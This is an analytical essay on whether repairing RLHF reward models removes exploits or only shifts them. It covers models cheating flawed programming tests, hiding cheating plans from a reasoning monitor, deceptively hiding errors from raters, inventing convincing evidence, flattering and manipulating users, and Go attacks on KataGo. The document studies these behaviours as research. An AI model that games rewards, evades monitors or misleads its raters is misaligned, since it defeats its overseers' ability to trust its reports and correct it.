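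Later exploits may also require the policy to move further from its starting point. Shifting a policy entirely onto outputs that made up a share p of its original answers produces a KL divergence of about ln(1/p) nats. If the KL penalty has weight w, the shift is worthwhile only when those outputs score more than w · ln(1/p) above the starting policy's average. With a weight of 0.1, an exploit that began as one answer in 100 needs an advantage of 0.46 points, and one that began as one in 100 million needs 1.84. If the policy finds the common exploits first, the remaining ones need larger reward-model errors to outweigh the penalty.

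Each new exploit may or may not be milder than the last. Repairs that only lower scores also lower the highest available score. Once that maximum reaches the score of the best honest answer, an overrated answer has no advantage left. But the next exploit can score lower and still be worse, as happened over the first two repairs in the five-answer example. Real retraining can also raise some scores by mistake, which would create exploits that weren't there before.

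A developer can limit the search as well as repair the reward model. If the number of samples stays at 10,000, halving the share of overrated outputs lowers the chance of drawing an exploit from 63% to 39%, and halving it again lowers the chance to 22%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that behaves much like choosing the best of a fixed number of samples, however many the developer draws. The paper's reasoning is that outputs the starting policy rarely gives are more likely to be exploits. Huang and colleagues have a similar method that relies less on high scores when answers are rare, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems didn't fall as the number of samples grew.

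The drawback, as with a strong KL penalty, is that such limits keep out rare improvements as well as rare exploits.

A developer who stops policy training early doesn't have to choose a limit in advance, but has to notice when quality is about to fall. Wang and colleagues list several warning signs that can be detected without new labels, such as unusual patterns in the reward model's internal representations or a rapid change in the activity of the policy's final layer. They caution that a measure used during training can come under the same optimisation pressure as the reward and then fail in the same way.

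## Experiments in which one exploit replaced another

Baldo and colleagues, mostly from the health company Sword Health, give the most direct report of a language model finding new exploits after a repair. Their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. A second language model checks every reply against a running list of behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, and the reply loses half a point for each listed behaviour it shows. In the counselling task, the list gained 20 behaviours over 200 training steps.

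They then tried to train the reward model itself to penalise the 20 listed behaviours. In each new comparison, the preferred reply showed none of the behaviours and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but showed at least one of them. Adding these pairs, about 15,000 in total, barely changed the reward model's test accuracy.

When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its ratings on the counselling benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. Repeating the listing procedure with the new reward model produced 15 behaviours, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model after a developer has corrected specific biases.

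### Comparing the two lists

The lists overlap more than that description suggests. Both include an entry titled "Stacked multi-part questions", and several other entries on one list describe nearly the same fault as an entry on the other.

| Fault | Entries before retraining | Entries after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several questions at once | 1 | 2 |
| Restating the client's words at length | 2 | 2 |
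| Explaining why a technique works | 5 | 1 |
| Offering a menu of options | 1 | 1 |
| Reading too much into the client's words | 1 | 2 |
| Elaborate hypothetical framing | 1 | 1 |
| Over-detailed instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Filler openings, hedging, reassurance, dashes and other habits | 8 | 0 |
| Very short replies, empty sign-offs and other habits | 0 | 5 |

On this grouping, ten of the 15 later entries have a close counterpart among the first 20. A stricter reader would match fewer, but the retrained model still rewarded some of what the new pairs were meant to penalise. Stacked questions, for example, are an old exploit that retraining failed to remove, not a new one that replaced it.

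The eight behaviours that dropped off the list may have been fixed. The listing model may instead have missed them, because it is given only a small sample of the replies and adds at most one entry each time.

The best candidate for a new exploit is the very short reply, such as ending a conversation with only "Night." Most of the first 20 descriptions cite added length as a fault, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. The reward model may have learned to reward short replies, even curt ones. The same thing happened in the earlier example of answer length, where correcting one fault produced its opposite.

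Lists like these can also differ when the reward model hasn't been retrained. Baldo and colleagues trained another policy against the original reward model, in simulated conversations where the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model had access to the policy's earlier replies and might have penalised repetition. Quality still rose and then fell, and the procedure listed 13 behaviours. About eight of them have counterparts among the first 20, roughly the same proportion as after retraining. The longer conversations may explain some of the differences, but the change in exploits after retraining may be no larger than the change between any two runs.

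In the first run, the five entries about explaining a technique joined the list at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. Either the check for duplicates was lax, or the policy kept finding versions of the same exploit that the current penalties missed, much as "nearest unblocked strategy" predicts. The penalties still helped. Late in training, the policy's average rating was 3.84 out of 6, compared with 3.39 for the policy trained on the reward model's score alone. Similar exploits do limited harm if a developer can penalise each one soon after it appears.

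### What the retraining test leaves out

The test covers one retraining in one task, and it didn't use new human judgements. The original comparisons came from clinical psychologists' annotations. For the new ones, a language model identified replies that showed a listed behaviour, and the old reward model's scores determined which of the remaining replies were good enough to prefer.

That second choice could have preserved exploits. If the old reward model overrated replies that flattered the client, and flattery wasn't on the list of known faults, a flattering reply could be labeled as preferred because of its inflated score. The new pairs would then teach the new reward model to overrate flattery too. A psychologist comparing the same two replies might have chosen the other. So the experiment fairly tests an automated repair based on known faults, but it reveals little about the loop in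 which raters judge whatever the policy now produces.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the repair held. By the end of training on the original reward model, more than 90% of the policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours, and the average reply showed more than four. The same count for a policy trained on the retrained model would show whether those behaviours persisted. If they had become rare while quality still fell, new exploits would be to blame, but if they were still common, the reward model hadn't learned to stop rewarding them.

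### Repairing two flaws out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), who also worked on the Auditor experiments, tested switching in a setting where they knew every exploit in advance. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they trained a model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. The tests were incomplete, and the software that ran them had three flaws, each of which let a program register as passing without solving the problem. To measure whether programs worked, the researchers used a complete set of tests that they kept out of the initial training. They counted a program as cheating if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

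The share of answers that involved cheating passed 25% after about 164 training steps and had reached 40% by around step 180. The researchers then copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the model that the reward had changed.

In three of the copies, they repaired two flaws and left the third open. Sixty steps later, the model cheated through the open flaw in 49%, 54% or 61% of its answers, depending on which flaw it was, and this made up 85% to 91% of all the cheating in that copy. When asked about programs that used the open flaw, the model became better at explaining it 12 to 17 steps before it began using the flaw more.

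This shows that a policy can switch quickly when another exploit is available, but not that one always is, because the researchers deliberately left the third flaw open. That kept M, the largest error within the policy's reach, roughly constant. The evaluator was also a program, so repairing two flaws could not make it penalise cheating through the third, as retraining a reward model might. The experiment therefore doesn't test this kind of generalisation, which the argument that retraining removes exploits depends on.

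The copy with all three flaws repaired is therefore the most interesting one, but Beigi and colleagues say little about it. They were studying whether the model could recognise cheating, so they showed it a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how. The model answered all three questions well for 74% of the programs at the moment of copying and 73% after training with all three flaws repaired. They don't report a rate of cheating with that score, and it can't be inferred from the score, which was also about 73% in a copy that had almost stopped cheating.

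That copy trained on the complete tests. Its cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, so a sufficiently good evaluator removed nearly all of it. But developers who rely on human judgements use a reward model because no complete test exists, so they have nothing equivalent to switch to.

When training went back to the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, the model took only 22 steps to reach 25% cheating again, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the complete tests suppressed the cheating without removing the ability to cheat. But the cheating may have come back quickly partly because about 3% of answers were still cheating when the flawed tests returned, presumably far more than at the start of the original training. Lyu and colleagues found that hacking starts sooner when the policy already produces the exploit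 more often.

Under either explanation, if discarding old labels makes an exploit work again, a policy carried over from an earlier round would probably return to it much sooner than one restarted from the original model.

### Policies that fail to find the open exploit

A flaw only matters if the policy can find it, and some policies are poor at finding flaws. When Beigi and colleagues repeated their training with other models, one with 1.5 billion parameters cheated on 8% of answers by the end, compared with 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion.

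Size is only part of the explanation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit built into their tests. During reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Trying many variations of the training didn't change this. Some of what first looked like cheating was an honest attempt with faulty code that a weak test had let through.

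EleutherAI then trained several models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the unfamiliar tests in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. When prompted to look for exploits, both models did so in about 35% of cases, so they were about equally able to cheat in new ways.

The same incomplete repair could therefore look successful with one policy and fail with another. This also suggests that whether an exploit is replaced by another depends partly on the policy, not only on the reward model. If training on one set of exploits makes a policy more inclined to look for others, repairing the first set leaves that inclination in place, and the policy may need less searching to find the next exploit than it did to find the first.

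### Training a new policy on the final reward model

Older experiments with games and simulated robots tested repaired reward models differently, by checking whether a reward model that had worked well for one policy would also work for another trained from scratch.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games with a loop much like that of Christiano and colleagues. The reward model kept learning from new comparisons of the agent's play, up to 6,800 in total, and every comparison stayed in the training data. A program that knew the game's score supplied most of the labels. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

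Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). As the agents in those three games trained, the reward model's score rose sharply while the real game score collapsed. They had found loopholes that the original agent never used, or used only until new labels closed them.

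McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to run using 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied how long the robot's policy trained between batches of labels but kept the total number of labels fixed. More training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the finished reward model. They repeated the process ten times for each setting and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

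They suggest that a policy which improves quickly soon produces almost only good running, so most comparisons are between two good runs and few cover the stages between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, where the reward model has little training data, and may learn something other than running.

In one small grid world, longer training of the original policy did no comparable harm. In another grid world, where the goal was to stay in one of two rooms, the original policy rarely visited the other room, and individual reward models gave some unvisited squares very high scores by accident. New policies trained on a single reward model ranged from much better than the original to much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the one before it, because the models rarely gave accidental high scores to the same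 squares.

These results suggest that retraining may repair the reward model only on outputs like those the original policy produced during training. The loop labels the outputs of one policy as it learns, so another policy can reach parts of the reward model that nobody has checked. A low learning error on the current policy's outputs is therefore weak evidence that M has fallen.

The new policies trained on frozen reward models, however, so nobody labelled the loopholes they found, and the results don't show that labels fail to repair exploits. Ibarz and colleagues are more optimistic about labelling. They also saw reward and game score diverge during the ordinary training loop, especially when labels were noisy, but only temporarily. Lasting exploitation appeared only after they stopped collecting labels.

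Language models may also be less vulnerable to this failure. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy in every round, so each new reward model had to guide a fresh policy. That policy wrote reasonable answers from the start, and the first round's labels covered similar answers, whereas the robot's fresh policy began with random movements. Restarting a language model from a different base, or training a larger one on an old reward model, would come closer to the conditions that caused problems in the games.

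### Repeated repairs in the game of Go

Programs that play Go have the longest record of being repaired and then attacked again. They judge positions with a neural network that they train by playing against themselves. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that amateur players easily learn to recognise.

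KataGo corresponds to the reward model, and the attacker to the policy searching for the reward model's errors. The rules of Go determine who won, so the training signal is never wrong in the way a rater's judgment can be, and any remaining errors come from how KataGo learned.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker. However, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a repaired version that searched 4,096 steps before each move. When KataGo searched 100,000 steps, the attacker won 17.5% of games, though only 40 were played.

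Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later versions:

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, after practice on both attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

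The gift of two stones is clearly a different exploit. It works because KataGo gives the stones away where the rules forbid the recapture it needs. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The ring attacks look more like one exploit that kept working, in altered form, after two repairs.

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own loop for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defending program, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. With a modest amount of search, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had practised on. It also beat the earlier attackers, because games from previous rounds were still in its training data. Forgetting earlier attacks therefore can't explain the results that follow.

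The ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 search steps, using about a quarter of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker separately, starting from a version that had not yet learned the ring attack and giving it no access to the intermediate defenders. This attacker also learned to capture a ring, and it won 81% of games at 512 search steps with less than 5% of the defender's computation.

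All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who understands one version can defend against the rest, but the defenders seem to have learned each version separately. This narrow generalisation makes endless repair plausible, and it occurred in a game with an exact definition of winning. KataGo chooses its moves with the help of a learned estimate of who is winning, so the exact definition did not remove the need for a series of patches, although Arbital's chess example suggests that it would.

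Tseng and colleagues tried a different kind of neural network in case the original design was at fault, but the new program also lost to ring attacks. They suspect the training method instead. A program that only plays an opponent of the same strength, with the same way of reasoning, may never encounter the positions it needs to correct its mistake.

The repairs gave what Tseng and colleagues describe as partial protection, and the final defender was harder to beat when it searched more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also found that the attacker needed more computation than before for each percentage point of success against a repaired program. It suggests that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. If so, M would fall in practice for any attacker with limited computing power, even though errors remained.

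### What developers have reported

Companies that train large language models have published many examples of exploits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Japanese company Sakana AI, but none of them covers both a repair to the reward and the exploit that came next. In most of the cases, a model passed a programming test without doing the work that the test was meant to check. Sakana missed some of its system's exploits, which outside researchers found after the release.

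The closest example is an OpenAI experiment summarised in the same post. During training, OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model stopped writing about cheating, which left the monitor with less evidence, but it cheated only slightly less. This was a failed repair rather than a new exploit, because the cheating continued.

KataGo's history is more informative because outsiders could attack each repaired version. Similar evidence for a language model would need successive reward models, policies trained equally hard on each one, and a record of what those policies exploited. Among developers, Baldo and colleagues come closest to providing this, with two reward models.

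### Why other studies found improvement

These results seem to conflict with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose reward models improved over four rounds, and with Adv-RM, which made exploits harder to find. Three differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | Search after the repair | Source of the repair | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 training steps in every round | Labels on outputs of the latest policy | Gap between reward and gold score |
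| Adv-RM | The same search again, then new policies | Outputs that two reward models score very differently | Whether the search succeeds, and when quality falls |
| Baldo and colleagues | One new policy, trained as before | Pairs that penalise 20 listed behaviours | Whether quality still falls |
| Beigi and colleagues | More training of a policy that already cheats | Exact patches to known flaws | Rate of cheating |
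| Tseng and colleagues | Attackers trained for as long as the budget allows | Games against the latest attacker | Wins by new attackers |

The Go experiments show that a weak search can miss exploits. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new attacker did poorly against the defender it was training to beat. A researcher who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defender was secure. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those defenders even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues infer that the earlier attackers had become stuck and that the defenders were no more robust. The Adv-RM search that failed after two rounds may also have become stuck, as may a policy that finds no exploit in its first 6,000 steps.

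A developer who will train a policy for 6,000 steps only needs a reward model that resists exploitation for that long. An exploit that takes ten times as long to find is harmless in that run. Wolf and colleagues measured what such a developer needs to know. The results from the Go attackers are more relevant to a developer who plans to train for longer, use a larger policy or release the reward model for others to optimise against.

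The labels also differed in breadth. Wolf and colleagues compared pairs of the policy's own answers without deciding beforehand what was wrong with them, so their labels could penalise faults nobody had named. Baldo and colleagues could penalise only what was on their list. The nine-round Go defender played many games but faced only one new opponent per round, each a modified version of the last. Tseng and colleagues identify lack of diversity in training and defences that fail to generalise efficiently as the two main gaps. Bai and colleagues address the lack of diversity by labelling outputs from several policies at once, and the failures of new policies in the Atari games are a reason to do this.

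How each study measures success may matter most. Baldo and colleagues ask whether quality eventually falls while reward rises. By that standard, the favourable studies also failed, since neither Wolf and colleagues nor Adv-RM eliminated overoptimisation. They count as successes because they narrowed the gap or delayed the decline. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model might have counted as a partial success on the same basis. But with only one policy trained on each reward model, a modest delay in the decline would be hard to distinguish from chance.

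## Whether the remaining errors are those raters cannot see

Even if retraining repairs every exploit that raters notice, the raters' own mistakes remain. Drift is the claim that these mistakes make up a growing share of the error that is left.

### What the labels filter out

A policy trained against a flawed reward model produces some good outputs, some that raters can tell are bad, and some that are bad in ways raters miss. Raters reject the ones they can tell are bad, and the next reward model scores similar outputs lower. Raters approve of both the good outputs and the ones whose flaws they miss, so their labels can't distinguish between the two. After enough rounds, a high score means that raters would approve of the output, whether or not it is good.

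Labels can also strengthen an error. If one answer to a medical question contains an invented statistic and another states that no good figure exists, a rater with no time to check the statistic may prefer the answer with the number. Each such preference trains the next reward model to score invented numbers higher, and the next policy will produce more of them.

Raters miss faults for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. They may never see the relevant evidence, or they may lack the time or knowledge to check it. They may also notice that an answer is flattering and like it anyway. Extra time would help a rater check a long program, but it probably wouldn't make a rater less receptive to flattery.

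### A larger share or a larger amount

In the weak form of drift, rater error becomes a larger share of the total error. This requires only that retraining shrink learning error proportionally faster than rater error, so it is close to restating that retraining works. For example, if learning error falls from 4 to 0.5 over several rounds while rater error falls from 1 to 0.8, the total drops from 5 to 1.3, but the raters' share of it rises from 20% to 62%.

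The strong form of the claim is that the amount of rater error grows. This can happen only if the policy can reach outputs that raters misjudge more badly than its current ones, and the new reward model scores those outputs higher than the alternatives.

A simple statistical model helps here. Let quality vary across outputs with a standard deviation of 1, and let rater error be independent of quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. An output that raters place j points above average then has an expected quality of

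j × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8j

As the rating rises from 2 to 5, the expected quality rises from 1.6 to 4 and the expected rater error from 0.4 to 1. Choosing higher-rated outputs increases the raters' error, but it increases quality four times as much.

Now add learning error, also normal and independent, and let retraining reduce its variance. These are the expected values for an output whose score is three standard deviations above the average score:

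| Variance of learning error | Quality | Rater error | Learning error | Rater error as a share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 2.45 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 0 | 2.68 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |

Both forms of drift occur in this table, yet the outputs improve in every row. In the first row, nearly half of the selection acts on learning error. As learning error shrinks, that selection shifts to the raters' judgement, which is four parts quality to one part error. A rise in rater error is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. The rise is harmful when it comes at the expense of quality, which never happens in this model.

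### When choosing higher-rated outputs stops helping

The model's good behaviour depends on the assumptions that large errors are extremely rare and that errors are independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when these assumptions don't hold.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and quality is normal as before. Error alone then gives an ordinary output a rating above 10 about once in 1,000 times, while the chance that an output's quality is above 10 is less than one in 10²³. So nearly everything rated that highly is an ordinary output that raters have badly misjudged. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the average quality of outputs rated above a threshold falls back to the average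 of all outputs as the threshold rises.

A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. With the same error distribution, a policy that used outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 replies would raise its average score by at least 10 points, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Its other 99,999 replies would be no better than before. By comparison, raising the average of a normally distributed error by 10 standard deviations would require at least 50 nats. This shows only that such a policy exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement.

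They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 replies from a chat model. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found a sequence that scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. But the chat model was so unlikely to produce this sequence that using it in 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so rarer ones with more extreme scores may exist.

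That test concerns reward models' scores, whereas drift depends on people's errors. Raters are probably less prone to enormous errors. On a five-point scale, they can't overrate anything by more than four points. In comparisons, an output can lead by 10 points only if raters prefer it about 22,000 times for every time they reject it, and ordinary carelessness would prevent such consistency. Kwa and colleagues also list bounding the reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case.

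A link between error and quality is harder to dismiss. Adapting one of their examples, suppose raters recognise very good and very bad answers perfectly, but misjudge middling ones (those within one standard deviation of average quality) at random, with a standard deviation of 2. Raters are then unbiased at every level of quality, and their errors are light-tailed. Even so, an answer rated above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to be a misjudged middling answer as a truly exceptional one, and selecting for ever higher ratings would keep producing middling answers.

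Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation because the errors depended in some way on quality, since independent, light-tailed errors would have let it rise. For drift, it therefore matters which answers raters get wrong, as well as how often.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Errors depend on quality in a predictable way when the policy can influence what raters see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while raters judge it from a log. The raters form a belief about what happened from the log and compare logs based on that belief. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so the reward model has no learning error left. It therefore describes where retraining would end up if the reward model predicted raters perfectly.

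Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the policy's work by more, on average, and rate it higher.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate the policy's work by less, on average, while the work itself is worse.

Whenever the raters' favourite policy differs from the best one, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof is short. For any policy,

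average J − average Q = average overestimation − average underestimation

The raters' favourite has a higher J and a lower Q than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which means that raters overestimate the favourite more than the best policy, or underestimate it less. The theorem requires that the same events always produce the same log, and that neither policy is best by both standards.

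As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −3, and a failure with the error hidden −4. Attempts succeed half the time, so an honest attempt is worth 1.5 on average and an attempt that hides any error is worth 1. A rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at p, an empty log earns −4p. Hiding errors then earns an average of 3 − 2p, which beats the honest 1.5 unless the rater thinks there is at least a 75% chance that an empty log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a similar example, the agents stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

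Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so raters may suspect that the assistant did nothing. The assistant can prove that it did the work by printing a long log, which the raters would prefer not to read. If they are suspicious enough, it learns to print the log every time. The raters' judgement becomes more accurate while the assistant's work gets worse, so a developer who watched only for rising rater error would miss the problem.

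A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can sometimes learn more from the same labels. The reward model can then take those beliefs into account instead of treating each rating as a judgment of what really happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the labels didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from comparisons how much worse the raters would consider hiding them. With real raters, the developer would also have to estimate their beliefs, which differ from person to person.

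### Testing whether trained models mislead people

Wen and colleagues tested this with people in 2024, using 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards. Besides the programming task, they had a model answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it against two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of such arguments and the other to a public collection of comparisons between chatbots.

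The 35 evaluators in this task could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged programs had more time and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
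|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

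In its arguments, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

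Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for correct answers and had people judge the policies' answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing only when the reward favors convincing wrong answers.

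### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training program gave the question-answering model only a small part of each story. After this truncation, 86–88% of the passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had no access to the story during training. Neither the policy nor the reward models usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so the policy could raise its score only by arguing better.

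Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy didn't. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Training against the reward model based on chatbot comparisons now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Lack of information therefore explains most of the failure to learn, and the original model's weakness may explain some of the rest.

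The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code that is harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment without these limits. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information part of the design, because people who check answers in practice can't read everything either.

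The original experiment now seems to show what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can tell who is right. This happens in practice, for instance on questions at the limits of current knowledge. But the experiment exaggerates the effect on questions that the policy could learn to answer, because the easiest way to seem right on those is often to give the correct answer.

The replication didn't include human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. A policy can be right more often and still be more convincing when it's wrong. If people had judged the corrected model and approved its wrong answers at the rates in the table's second row (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), they would have caught a smaller proportion of its errors after training. But the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen, from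 24% to 20%.

### Other measurements after a single round

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) put four models with up to 7 billion parameters through the usual stages of RLHF, using Anthropic's public human comparisons. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25% on average. The models also agreed with stereotyped statements more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%.

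However, most of both changes appeared during supervised fine-tuning on the answers raters had preferred, before anyone optimised a policy against a reward. That points to faults in the preferred answers more than to a policy learning to exploit the raters' weaknesses. Leaks of private information, by contrast, rose mainly in the later stage. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons which reward helpfulness make a model more likely to comply when someone asks for information it should protect. Training did improve the models' recognition of morally wrong actions, and the share they missed fell from 57% to around 40%.

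*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to showing rater error growing under optimisation. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the shopping benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Ratings rose as honesty fell, which the harmful form of drift requires, but the study did not retrain the reward model, so it can't show a trend across rounds.

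### Users as raters

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators' feedback from users' feedback. They don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The model had started to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, lists several causes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something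 was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

People could see the fault, including some of the testers and many of the users who complained. The ratings used in training came from users who liked the flattery in the moment, or at least didn't object to it. By OpenAI's standard this was rater error, but different raters or a direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault.

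In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a similar incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and treated the others normally. This behavior could easily go unnoticed in an average rating or a small sample of conversations.

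In some runs, the experiment also tested a repair, in which another language model judged the outputs during training and filtered out harmful ones. This helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The selection argument predicts this, because harmful outputs that the filter fails to detect remain in training. But the filter was a language model and the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how quickly the same thing would happen with human raters.

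### Does correcting visible faults reward seeming good?

The researcher Ajeya Cotra expects this kind of selection to get worse as models become more capable. Her argument, in a 2022 essay and in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to it, concerns a future model that understands how people are training it. If raters penalise the model for a false claim, it could learn either to be honest or to avoid false claims that raters will catch. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour wherever raters can check. Where they can't, a model that has learned the second lesson can give whichever answer looks best, so it sometimes earns more reward, and training would then favour it.

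Cotra considers several ways to avoid this and thinks each would change the model's best strategy without making honesty the best one:

- *Better-informed raters.* Developers could have a model advise less informed people while better-informed ones judge its honesty. But somebody has to be the best-informed rater available, and the model can act as if that person is always watching. In her comparison, a medieval Church that used only its most brilliant scholars as raters would still have rewarded agreement with their mistakes.
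- *Required justifications.* A proof settles a mathematical claim, but in areas such as economics or policy the most persuasive argument isn't reliably the correct one.
- *More varied raters.* Some of their biases would cancel out, but a capable model may guess what kind of person is judging it, and flattery works on nearly everyone.
- *Tempting traps.* Developers could set up situations in which misbehaviour seems to pay and then punish it. Cotra accepts that this would deter some bad behaviour, including some that would have gone undetected, because the model couldn't always recognise a trap.

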